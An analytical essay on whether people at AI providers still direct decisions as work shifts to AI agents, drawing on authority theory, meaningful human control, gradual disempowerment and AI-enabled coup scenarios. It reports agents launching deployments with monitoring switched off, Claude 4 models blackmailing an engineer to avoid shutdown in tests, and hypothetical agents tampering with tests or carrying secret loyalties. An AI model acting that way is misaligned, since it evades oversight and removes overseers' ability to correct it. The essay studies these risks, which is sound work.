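# Whether AI companies' own decisions remain under human direction

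## What AI providers decide, and what it means for people to direct those decisions

AI providers are companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable ones at a given time) and set how those models behave for everyone who uses them. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. When a provider changes how its model handles a question about medicine or an election, the answer changes for every user who has not asked for something different. People at the company used to do nearly all the work behind such a change, including writing the rules and training examples, running the experiments and checking the results. They now hand much of this work to the models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own count of roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering inside the company at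 any one time in August 2026. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one.

The question is whether people at these companies still make the decisions in substance or mostly approve what AI systems propose. The answer may differ by type of decision. It matters for two worries about power. One is concentration of control, in which a small number of people could come to decide for many. The other is human disempowerment, in which people, including those formally in charge, could stop shaping outcomes at all.

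### The decisions a provider makes

The most public decisions concern the behaviour document, a written statement of how a provider wants its model to act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal process in which anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad set of stakeholders from different departments approves the final updates. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits "several Claude models" alongside five named people and many other contributors. AI systems have therefore already had some part in writing the rules for AI systems, though the credit doesn't specify whether the models drafted passages or only commented on them.

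Much of a behaviour document consists of defaults, which are what a model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to supply the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model opens with ethical questions about the venture. A public health official might well prefer the ethical questions, and technical skill can't settle who is right, a point OpenAI itself makes about value judgements in general. Policy staff, researchers and lawyers have usually argued such cases out among themselves. Users can override a default by asking for something else, but they can't override the smaller set of hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb.

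A sentence in a document affects a model only if somebody turns it into a training target, meaning the examples, scoring rules and graders that push the model towards some answers and away from others. (A grader is a model or program that scores another model's answers.) In the tobacco case, the training target might be an instruction to the grader to score the plain business plan higher than the lecture. If the grader scores the lecture higher instead, the model will learn to lecture, whatever the document says. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that all other training should be consistent with the constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. Researchers and engineers have traditionally chosen the targets, often in more detail than any executive would read.

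Research priorities determine what the next model will be able to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Individual researchers have made most of the small choices in this process, while research leaders and executives have made the ones that require the most resources. OpenAI recently made a choice of the second kind when it put computing power it could have used elsewhere into the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents on the problem for 88 hours.

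Providers also decide how to use their models internally, before or without any release to the public. A typical decision is how much computing power an agent may use for experiments before it must ask a person. Engineering managers and security staff would ordinarily decide this, as they decide what a new employee may access.

AI companies also make large, costly decisions about whether to start, continue or stop a training run and whether to release a model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this form of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and meanwhile kept its largest planned run on hold. For releases, OpenAI's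 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. When OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on legal requirements in May, it wrote that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

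### Formal and real authority

For each of these decisions, somebody at the company has the right to decide, but whoever holds that right may not control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. In an ordinary large company, they note, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose. To rubber-stamp a proposal is to approve it without forming one's own judgement of it.

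Aghion and Tirole show with a formal model how differences in information separate the two kinds of authority. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. The more matters she has to approve, the less she can learn about each, and the more often she will accept what the subordinate proposes.

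A signature is weak evidence that the signer decided anything. Two executives at different companies might each approve a release. One has read the test results, seriously considered a delay, and would have refused if a single score had been worse. The other has a one-page summary and a queue of other approvals, and would have signed whatever the summary recommended. Their signatures look the same because a signature doesn't show what the signer would have done if the facts had been different.

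In Aghion and Tirole's account, the uninformed superior is right to rubber-stamp proposals, since by choosing for herself she would risk picking something worse. It is also hard to see how a large organisation could run if every approval required a new investigation. But in their examples, the real authority that a boss loses goes to another person, such as a division head or a manager. If the proposal comes from an AI system, it is much less clear that real authority has gone to any person. Perhaps it has gone to whoever trained and instructed the system, provided that the proposal reflects their intentions. Philosophers have worked on when this is so, though they started from a rather different problem.

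### Meaningful human control

That problem was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. During the 2010s, many governments and campaigners came to agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but they lacked an account of the phrase detailed enough to guide regulation or machine design. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one. They intended it to cover civilian systems too, including automated decision-making with machine learning.

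They first argue that human presence is not enough. A person "in the loop" may only push a button whenever a light goes on. Someone may influence part of a process but not the parts that matter morally. Or they may act deliberately but misunderstand what the system can do.

They propose two necessary conditions in place of mere presence. They adapt both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

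The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A training target can fail in the same way. Suppose a provider wants accurate answers but builds a grader that rewards confident ones. Nobody will notice the problem on questions where the confident answers are also accurate.

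The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understands it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. On this account, a provider's staff can have control over an agent without approving each step it takes, so long as someone set the terms earlier with a sound understanding of what would follow.

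Tracing can also fail because no individual both understands a system and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at an AI provider if researchers know that an evaluation is unreliable but regard release as a matter for the executives, while the executives accept responsibility for the release but trust the evaluation.

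The account requires a system to track relevant human reasons but leaves open whose, and deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral question. A system can meet both of the account's conditions and still pursue bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. Likewise, a provider's models could be under meaningful human control while answering to only five people. The account is also not easy to apply. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the debate so that designers can use the idea.

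For decisions inside a company, most of what is useful in all this survives translation into four plain questions:

1. Did a person set the aim, or did they adopt an aim that an AI system had suggested without considering others?
2. Did that person understand the options, including any that never reached them?
3. Did they have a real chance to choose otherwise, with enough time and information to refuse and with the standing to make a refusal stick?
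4. Did they keep the power to reverse the choice afterwards?

The questions about the aim and about choosing otherwise come from tracking, and the question about understanding comes from tracing. These three questions are close to what Chan and colleagues mean by oversight of AI research, which they define as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The question about reversal is closer to Aghion and Tirole's concept of formal authority, and it is separate because some decisions are much easier to reverse than others. If a policy lead approves a badly chosen default after a hurried reading, the company can change it later, though it will already have disadvantaged some users. Nobody can recover the computing power that a training run has used, so it matters much more there whether somebody understood the options beforehand.

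Human direction will usually be a matter of degree. A person may set a broad aim, such as "make the model better at chemistry", and leave an AI system to make every choice about what that means in practice.

### Execution, review, direction-setting and authorization

It also matters which part of the work a company has handed over. Pistillo and colleagues, who write for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and want governments to require more disclosure, distinguish several kinds of delegation. Execution is doing the work, such as writing research code or producing training data. Review is checking that work for quality and watching the agents for harmful behaviour. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving or refusing a step whose effects would be severe or hard to undo, such as a costly training run, a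 release, or a loosening of the controls on agents.

The line between execution and direction-setting is unclear in practice. When a researcher tells an agent to make code run faster on AI chips, the agent will make many small decisions about how to do it. Pistillo and colleagues treat these decisions as operational, and contrast them with the choices open to an automated researcher that could design a new kind of model. Many real tasks must fall between these two cases.

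Authorization is easier to tell apart from execution, and a company can delegate nearly all execution while keeping authorization. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. Pistillo and colleagues find, however, that consequential go/no-go decisions at the leading companies remain with people: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees, and the officers responsible for the companies' risk policies. A firm could let AI systems write all of its code and still require a named executive to approve each release.

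Their executive summary goes further and describes safety assessments and deployment decisions as increasingly passing to AI agents. Their evidence is a rise in the share of research work that Claude leads at Anthropic, which concerns how research tasks get done and does not show an AI system approving a release. Their more cautious finding, that people still give authorization, also has a weakness because it rests on the companies' own policy documents, which set out who has the right to approve a step. Those documents are good evidence of formal authority but very little evidence of real authority, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves warn that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision.

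## How control held by a few companies could pass out of human hands

A familiar worry about AI is that very many people will rely on models from a handful of companies, giving those companies a great deal of influence over what people read, believe and do. This assumes that people at the companies choose how the models behave. But if the staff rely on the models as heavily as customers do, the models would have the same kind of influence over the staff who make those choices.

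1. Providers choose their models' defaults, training targets and release dates, and these choices shape the behaviour of models that very many people use.
2. Only a few companies make such choices, so outsiders reasonably conclude that those companies, and in practice the people who run them, control how the models behave.
3. People at a company have this control only if they make the choices in substance, which means that they set the aims, understand the options and could have chosen differently.
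4. If they hand the choices to models and approve the results without judging them, they no longer make the choices in substance.
5. In that case nobody at the company has the control that outsiders attribute to it, even though its formal authority stays the same.

The main uncertainty is whether company staff actually hand decisions over to AI systems, and they may do so for some decisions but not others.

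Executives would lose control only over the choices they never notice, though these may be most of them. They could still change any default they noticed and disliked, and a court could still order them to. This loss of control could happen without any AI system carrying out a plan of its own. Suppose one agent drafts a rule about how to answer teenagers who ask about dieting, another writes the training examples, a grader scores the answers, and a further agent summarises the test results for a manager, who approves them. The model could end up stricter than anyone at the company would have chosen, even though none of the agents aimed at that.

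### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of how people could lose influence without anyone taking it from them. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, at least to a tolerable degree, and gives two reasons for this. The first is that people steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. The second is that institutions need people to do the work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for workers is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could manage without them.

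Governments are the clearest case. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from risks being overthrown. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems did most of the paid work and much of the policing, other governments might become less responsive too. Elections could continue as before and politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

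People influence what firms produce by spending the money they earn from work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI systems replaced most human labour and governments did not redistribute the proceeds on a very large scale, most people would lose their influence over production.

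Competition pushes institutions in this direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind firms that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely. People could lose influence this way even if every AI system involved did exactly what its operator asked.

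Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence governments as well as be restrained by them, so institutions may not correct each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying. When a government taxes AI to support displaced workers, they come to depend on the government, while it no longer depends on them.

The paper also argues that the loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. The argument about providers doesn't need nearly so strong a claim. The paper supports it with reasoning about incentives and with historical comparisons, which are limited because even the oil states still have human soldiers and officials. The more modest claim, that an institution has less reason to listen to people it no longer needs, seems hard to deny.

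### The mechanism inside a provider

Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, so applying their mechanism to a single company extends their argument. A provider has needed researchers, engineers and policy staff for their labour, and has got their judgement too. An engineer who writes training examples by hand may notice that the rule behind them is silly. A researcher whose manager asks her to leave out an awkward result can refuse, resign or complain. Staff can also act together, as when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. A provider that can't build its next model without such people has a reason to take them seriously, but that reason gets weaker as agents do more of the work.

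The argument about entire economies applies imperfectly to a single AI company. A provider's staff are a small and unusual group, so their influence was never the public's. A company's leaders could also decide next month to put people back in charge of a task, which nobody can do for an entire economy. But this would get harder the longer they waited if the company had stopped hiring and training people who could do the task.

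Competition gives providers a strong reason to delegate work to AI agents. In their report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues point out that a research process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. They cite Amdahl's law, a computer science result about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and agents can do any part of it in almost no time. Giving agents 10 days' worth of the work cuts the project to 90 days, which makes it about 11% faster. If agents already do all but 20 days' worth, giving them another 10 doubles the speed. So the benefit of delegating grows as less human work remains, and the last work left to people is likely to be judgement and approval.

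Pistillo and colleagues quote a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If so, a session that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time. The true gain is probably smaller, because someone with several sessions open will leave most of them waiting without being delayed herself. The companies also have another reason to hurry, since Anthropic, again quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, expects that an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors.

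Companies can resist the pressure. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for the industry to pace its progress. A few companies can also reach an agreement more easily than all the firms in an economy. But without an agreement, a provider that keeps people involved slows only itself down, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

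Customers and investors already limit what staff at these companies can do, so people have less control to lose than the argument might suggest. A policy lead has never been able to choose a default that would drive away half the subscribers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite work by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that enforce a single purpose and can be legally obliged to harm human welfare. But the market leaves many choices open, and people could still lose control of those. It probably doesn't settle, for example, whether a model should raise ethical questions about a tobacco company's business plan, so staff have had to decide such things themselves. They could also resist commercial pressure to some extent by arguing that a profitable default was a bad one. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow existing incentives more effectively, including those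 that are bad for people.

A provider without staff would still answer to its customers, who could leave. As long as those customers are people, human preferences would have some effect on the models. This influence would be fairly blunt, because customers can tell that they dislike a product, but few could work out which training target had made it worse.

Another reply is that all large organisations delegate, and a chief executive who relies on her division heads has not lost human control of the company. Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that much of the delegation at AI providers is ordinary. But when a division head makes the real decision, a person has made it, and that person can have doubts, explain herself to a court or go to the press. Division heads also differ from one another, so a bad assumption held by one may not be shared by the next, while thousands of agents running on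 the same model can share a blind spot. Division heads do not usually train their own replacements, whereas agents at a provider increasingly help build the next model. These differences do not make delegating to AI wrong in general, and having an agent write routine code seems much like having a junior engineer do it. They matter most for choices that nobody else will look at.

### A few leaders with an obedient workforce

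In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from nearly the same observation as Kulveit and colleagues but have a different worry. They note that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and produce. Those people can refuse, which spreads power around. If AI systems can do this work and reliably obey, whoever gives the orders no longer has to persuade anybody. On this view, the power that staff lose goes to the people at the top.

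"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize control of a country. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

All three could begin inside an AI company. In 2025, when Davidson and colleagues were writing, many employees could use versions of their companies' most capable models with few safety restrictions, because they needed them for research. If AI systems took over the research, employees would no longer need this access, and perhaps only senior leaders would keep it. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that it made her more productive. She could then have her AI workforce build a secret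 loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into later ones, without any other person knowing. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might be able to run between a million and ten billion AI workers at once. They expect the company to have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, and they divide this by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This assumes that AI by then does as much with each operation as a brain does.

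AI could remove the need for staff cooperation in a provider's everyday decisions, not only in a coup. Suppose a chief executive wants the company's model to be gentler on a politician she needs as an ally. Today she would need policy staff to write the rule and researchers to train the model to follow it, and some of them would object or tell a journalist. With an obedient AI workforce, she could give the instruction in the morning and have the new default by the evening. An outsider counting the human decisions at her company would find very few, but would be wrong to conclude that the company had slipped out of human control, because she would still be directing it.

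Davidson and colleagues write about AI far more capable than the systems of their day, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. The full argument also requires AI systems that obey, at least until the leader has what she wants. Agents in 2026 are not that dependable. Pistillo and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's agents have launched other deployments with the company's monitoring switched off. Still, the systems need only be more obedient than the people they replace, who may refuse an improper order.

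### Faithful delegates

The two diagnoses differ on whether someone who commands an obedient AI workforce really controls what it does. One natural view is that she does, because a faithful delegate extends its principal's control, as a good secretary does. The economist Tyler Cowen seems to have had a similar thought about *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi criticizes Cowen's response for assuming that people will own all AI systems and will therefore control them. Many owners, thezvi argues, will let their systems act on their own because this is more efficient, and owners who don't will lose out to those who do. Owners would keep the right to step in but could rarely use it without falling behind competitors.

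This reply works well against the claim that ownership guarantees control, but less well against the claim about faithful delegates. If an agent does what its principal would have wanted, the principal has no need to step in. Kulveit and colleagues even list AI delegates among their possible remedies, in the hope that such delegates could represent people's interests accurately while keeping up with the competition.

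Whether people keep control when they delegate to an AI agent depends largely on whether they already have a view for it to follow. Suppose a policy lead at an AI company has thought hard about election questions and wants the company's model to report each party's position in terms its supporters would accept. An agent that applies her standard to ten thousand test questions gives her more control than she would have alone, since she could have reached perhaps a hundred of them. Now suppose she has no view beforehand, asks the agent what the company's policy on election questions should be, finds the answer sensible and adopts it. The agent may have done everything she asked, but the policy came from the agent's training and the way she happened to word her request.

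Aghion and Tirole's model supports the same conclusion. An obedient AI workforce would remove most of the conflict over aims between a chief executive and her subordinates, but she would know no more than before, so she would have strong reason to approve more of their work and check less of it. She could get her way on anything she cared enough to specify, but would have little say over the rest.

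She would also need a way to check whether the delegate was faithful. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whom Pistillo and colleagues quote, has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Until a lab solves both, the claim that AI delegates extend human control is partly about systems that don't exist yet.

### Conflicting remedies

The right remedy depends on which diagnosis is correct. If the danger is that a few leaders gain control, other people need to be able to stop them. Davidson and colleagues want behaviour documents to forbid models from helping with coups or secret loyalties. They also want security measures that hold up against a company's own senior executives, and they want dangerous capabilities shared with auditors and with legislators from all major parties. If the danger is that nobody has control, people need to start making decisions again.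 Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limits on how far AI systems may act alone. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since companies would have strong incentives to get round them.

Some measures would help with one problem but worsen the other. A law requiring the chief executive to approve every significant change to a model's defaults would put a person back in the process, but it would also strengthen the person Davidson and colleagues most want to restrain. A model trained to refuse improper orders, even from the chief executive, would limit her power, but it would have to judge which orders are improper, so some authority would pass to an AI system. That may well be acceptable if people have settled the rule for refusing orders in advance and can change it later.

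Similarly, having more competing providers could make control less concentrated but speed up disempowerment. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into a single project, because its leaders would have no rivals to keep them in check. They accept, however, that a merger could ease the race between developers. That race is one of the main things pushing providers to delegate.

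Davidson and colleagues make at least one proposal that would help with both problems. They suggest that different human teams should control different stages of AI development, even once AI systems could do all of it. A leader would then need the cooperation of several groups of people, and each group would have to understand its stage well enough to run it. This would slow development, so a provider might hesitate to do it alone.

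Both diagnoses could be true of the same company at once. Its chief executive might have more personal control than any of her predecessors over the questions that interest her, such as how the model talks about her company, while thousands of smaller defaults came from a process nobody directed. One problem could also lead to the other. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that some of the dynamics that might let misaligned AI systems seize power might equally let the people who control AI do so. Davidson and colleagues consider a leader who seizes power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and keeps it until they take it for themselves. By then she would have removed many of the people who might have warned her.

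### Whether delegation has reached decisions

The argument so far is about what could happen. In their November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case that it has begun to happen. They use "Handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate all functions of AI research and development to agents, and they expect it to continue until no person directs, does, reviews or authorizes the work.

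Pistillo and colleagues most fear a third possibility, in which control passes to AI systems with aims of their own. An agent with the wrong aims that helped to train its successor could pass those aims on and tamper with the tests that would have revealed them. The successor would be more capable and could do the same, in what they call a misalignment cycle. They report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This is evidence that such an agent could go unnoticed, but not that one is already at work. People could also lose control of a provider's decisions without any such agent.

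The report's summary makes a stronger claim than its detailed discussion about whether companies have begun to delegate decisions, and the detailed discussion is the better guide. According to the detailed discussion, decision-making is the least advanced part of the process. People still set the higher-level research directions and make the go/no-go decisions, though it says companies "may soon" begin to delegate both. The summary relies on the share of research work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise it, correct it and approve the results. The rise suggests that people are making fewer of the detailed choices along the way.

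Part of the trouble may be that the meaning of "handoff" has changed. In Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it meant people giving AI systems significant decision-making power. By November it covered the delegation of every research function, including writing code. Handoff in the wider sense is clearly well advanced, but a reader who has the narrower sense in mind will take that claim to mean that AI systems are already making the big decisions.

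Pistillo and colleagues see an early sign that decision-making is starting to move away from people in one Anthropic project, where agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was the only meaningful thing left for a person to do. Their reading is fair, since choosing experiments is a kind of decision, but a person still set the direction. Anthropic also says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of its research that the company has measured.

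On this evidence, people at the leading companies still make the large decisions, at least formally, while agents make more and more of the small ones. These small decisions can strongly affect the large ones. For example, a research leader can choose only among the directions that reach her, and she may judge them by experiments that an agent designed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company-wide average could also hide a line of research in which agents already lead every task. Anthropic has published its figures only as overall shares, so outsiders can't tell whether any such line exists.

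## How a written policy becomes a model's default behaviour

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec. One change, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed maths at school, which he didn't. The model could correct the mistake and stop, correct it in passing and go on to describe how Einstein really did at school, or answer as if he had failed. Staff can write down which of these they want as the default, but turning that sentence into the model's behaviour takes thousands of smaller choices, and models now make many of them.

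OpenAI leaves training details out of the Model Spec because they can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The steps below therefore combine practices that OpenAI and Anthropic have described separately, with the Einstein question as an example.

### From text to behaviour

Staff start by writing a rule, for example that the model should briefly correct a false premise and then answer the question the user probably meant to ask. In doing so, they choose the aim and settle at least one disagreement, since some people would rather have an answer than a correction. They also pick a few examples. OpenAI prefers hard cases near a boundary, usually with both a good answer and a bad one. But a short rule won't cover a novelist who knows the premise is false, or a premise that half the country believes.

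Next, developers ask a model to write several thousand questions that contain false premises, with a few answers to each. They choose the instruction, the model and the number of questions, but leave the choice of false premises to the model. It may produce many schoolbook myths about Einstein and Napoleon and hardly any false beliefs about drug doses, and nobody will notice the imbalance unless someone counts the questions on each topic.

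A grader then scores the answers. Staff give it the rule and decide how much its scores count. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users, and the weight it gives each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The grader decides what the rule means in thousands of cases, including some that staff might debate at length. For example, it has to judge whether a three-sentence correction is brief, and whether "crime is getting worse" is a false premise or merely a disputed one.

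Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. People choose how long training lasts and what else the model trains on, but they can't directly choose what it learns. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the user, it might learn more broadly that protecting itself from blame matters more than the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model that gets high scores for correcting people about Einstein might become pedantic about other subjects too.

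Models also help to test the result. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents at frontier companies generate test data and test environments, then filter, summarise and analyse the findings. People choose what to test for and what score is good enough. OpenAI has published tests for the Model Spec, but warns that they cover only text and are few for such a broad document. If the model that wrote the training questions also writes the test questions, it may well leave out drug doses both times, and the new default would then pass without being tested on them.

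Finally, staff revise the policy or the model where the two conflict. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, so it expects some gaps. Anthropic promises to report such gaps in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI works to change one or the other. Changing the document can be sensible, since training may produce a better behaviour than the one the document describes, but it can also turn an accident of training into the official rule. Whether people chose that default depends on how seriously they considered the alternative.

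### How models took over the middle steps

A few years ago people did most of the middle steps by hand. Hired raters compared pairs of answers, and a program learned to predict which ones they would prefer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described an Anthropic method that gave much of the rating to a model. In the first stage, a model answered questions meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness. People still rated answers for helpfulness and wrote the principles, 16 for each stage. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group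 should do it in future.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety policy. The model receives a question with the relevant part of the policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A grader that also has the policy discards the poor attempts. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining attempts with the policy removed from the question, so that the model learns to recall the rule and reason from it. In a further stage, a grader that has the policy scores new answers. People write the policy but none of the sample reasoning or answers.

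Models' share of the work has grown since. Pistillo and colleagues find that AI agents now generate and filter data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and supply the reward signal in later stages. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of data that can be used to train later versions of Claude, including conversations, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself, that creating and grading training data is a more important use of such a document than giving it to the model as instructions (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026).

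*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed public example. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers at Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 sample conversations in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this reduced the rate of misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then instructed the model that wrote the samples to think carefully about ethics and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training so that only the better reasoning remained. Training on these samples reduced the rate to about 3%.

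In the researchers' best dataset, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The researchers broke the constitution into sections and generated scenarios in which somebody wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted and reviewed the user's question. After a first answer, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The dataset contained 3 million tokens of text (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) and worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, with a rate of about 1%. The rate was 2% without Claude's review of the question, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without the final rewrite.

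So in the most important step, a model worked out what the constitution required in a particular conversation. People directed the project in other ways. They noticed the bad behaviour, tried several remedies and measured each step. They also had Sonnet 4 do the writing because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the fault they wanted to remove. Their dataset is also small enough to check. Three million tokens are a little over 2 million words, which one person could read in about a month of working days, while 85 million tokens would take more than two years. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude learned the constitution better from documents about it than from conversations about it, but they don't fully know why.

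### Who writes the documents

Claude's constitution has identifiable human authors. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it and led several rounds of revision. Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections, including those on honesty and on concentrations of power. According to the acknowledgements, Claude models also gave feedback on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text" for the human authors.

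A first draft has some influence on the final text, because editors tend to correct what is there and overlook what is missing. Someone who asked Claude for a passage on honesty and then polished it may not have considered other ways of treating the subject. But Askell wrote most of the text herself, and more than 30 colleagues commented on it, so Claude's role looks much closer to assisting people than to writing the text for their approval.

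Anthropic also asks current Claude models for their views on its constitution, and hopes to develop more formal ways of hearing their objections. Their approval is weak evidence that the rules are good, since Anthropic trained them to have the values the constitution describes, so an objection would be more informative. OpenAI mentions no models among the contributors to its Model Spec.

Most of the outside input to Anthropic's document came from people the company knew to ask. The acknowledgements list 17 external commenters, including a Catholic bishop, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and two of the three people who wrote "AI-Enabled Coups". They don't mention a public survey. Anthropic had earlier surveyed the public in the experiment behind *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and researchers trained a model on the result.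 That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well on language and maths.

OpenAI also surveyed the public for *Collective alignment* (2025), asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. Models did part of the work in this survey. The prompts were synthetic, according to OpenAI, though inspired by realistic scenarios. A summary by the vendor OwnYourAI adds that OpenAI used its own model GPT-5 Thinking to rank answers by the Model Spec, and that participants agreed with this ranking 80% of the time on average. If so, the 80% measures agreement with a model's reading of the Model Spec, and agreement with the Spec itself could be higher or lower if the model misread it.

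The two companies also differ over how much the text should settle. Anthropic has moved away from training Claude on a list of separate principles, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. The new document is 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, and much of it explains reasons. Askell and colleagues hope that in most cases Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rules they might have given it. OpenAI is more worried about leaving things out. It argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would decide.

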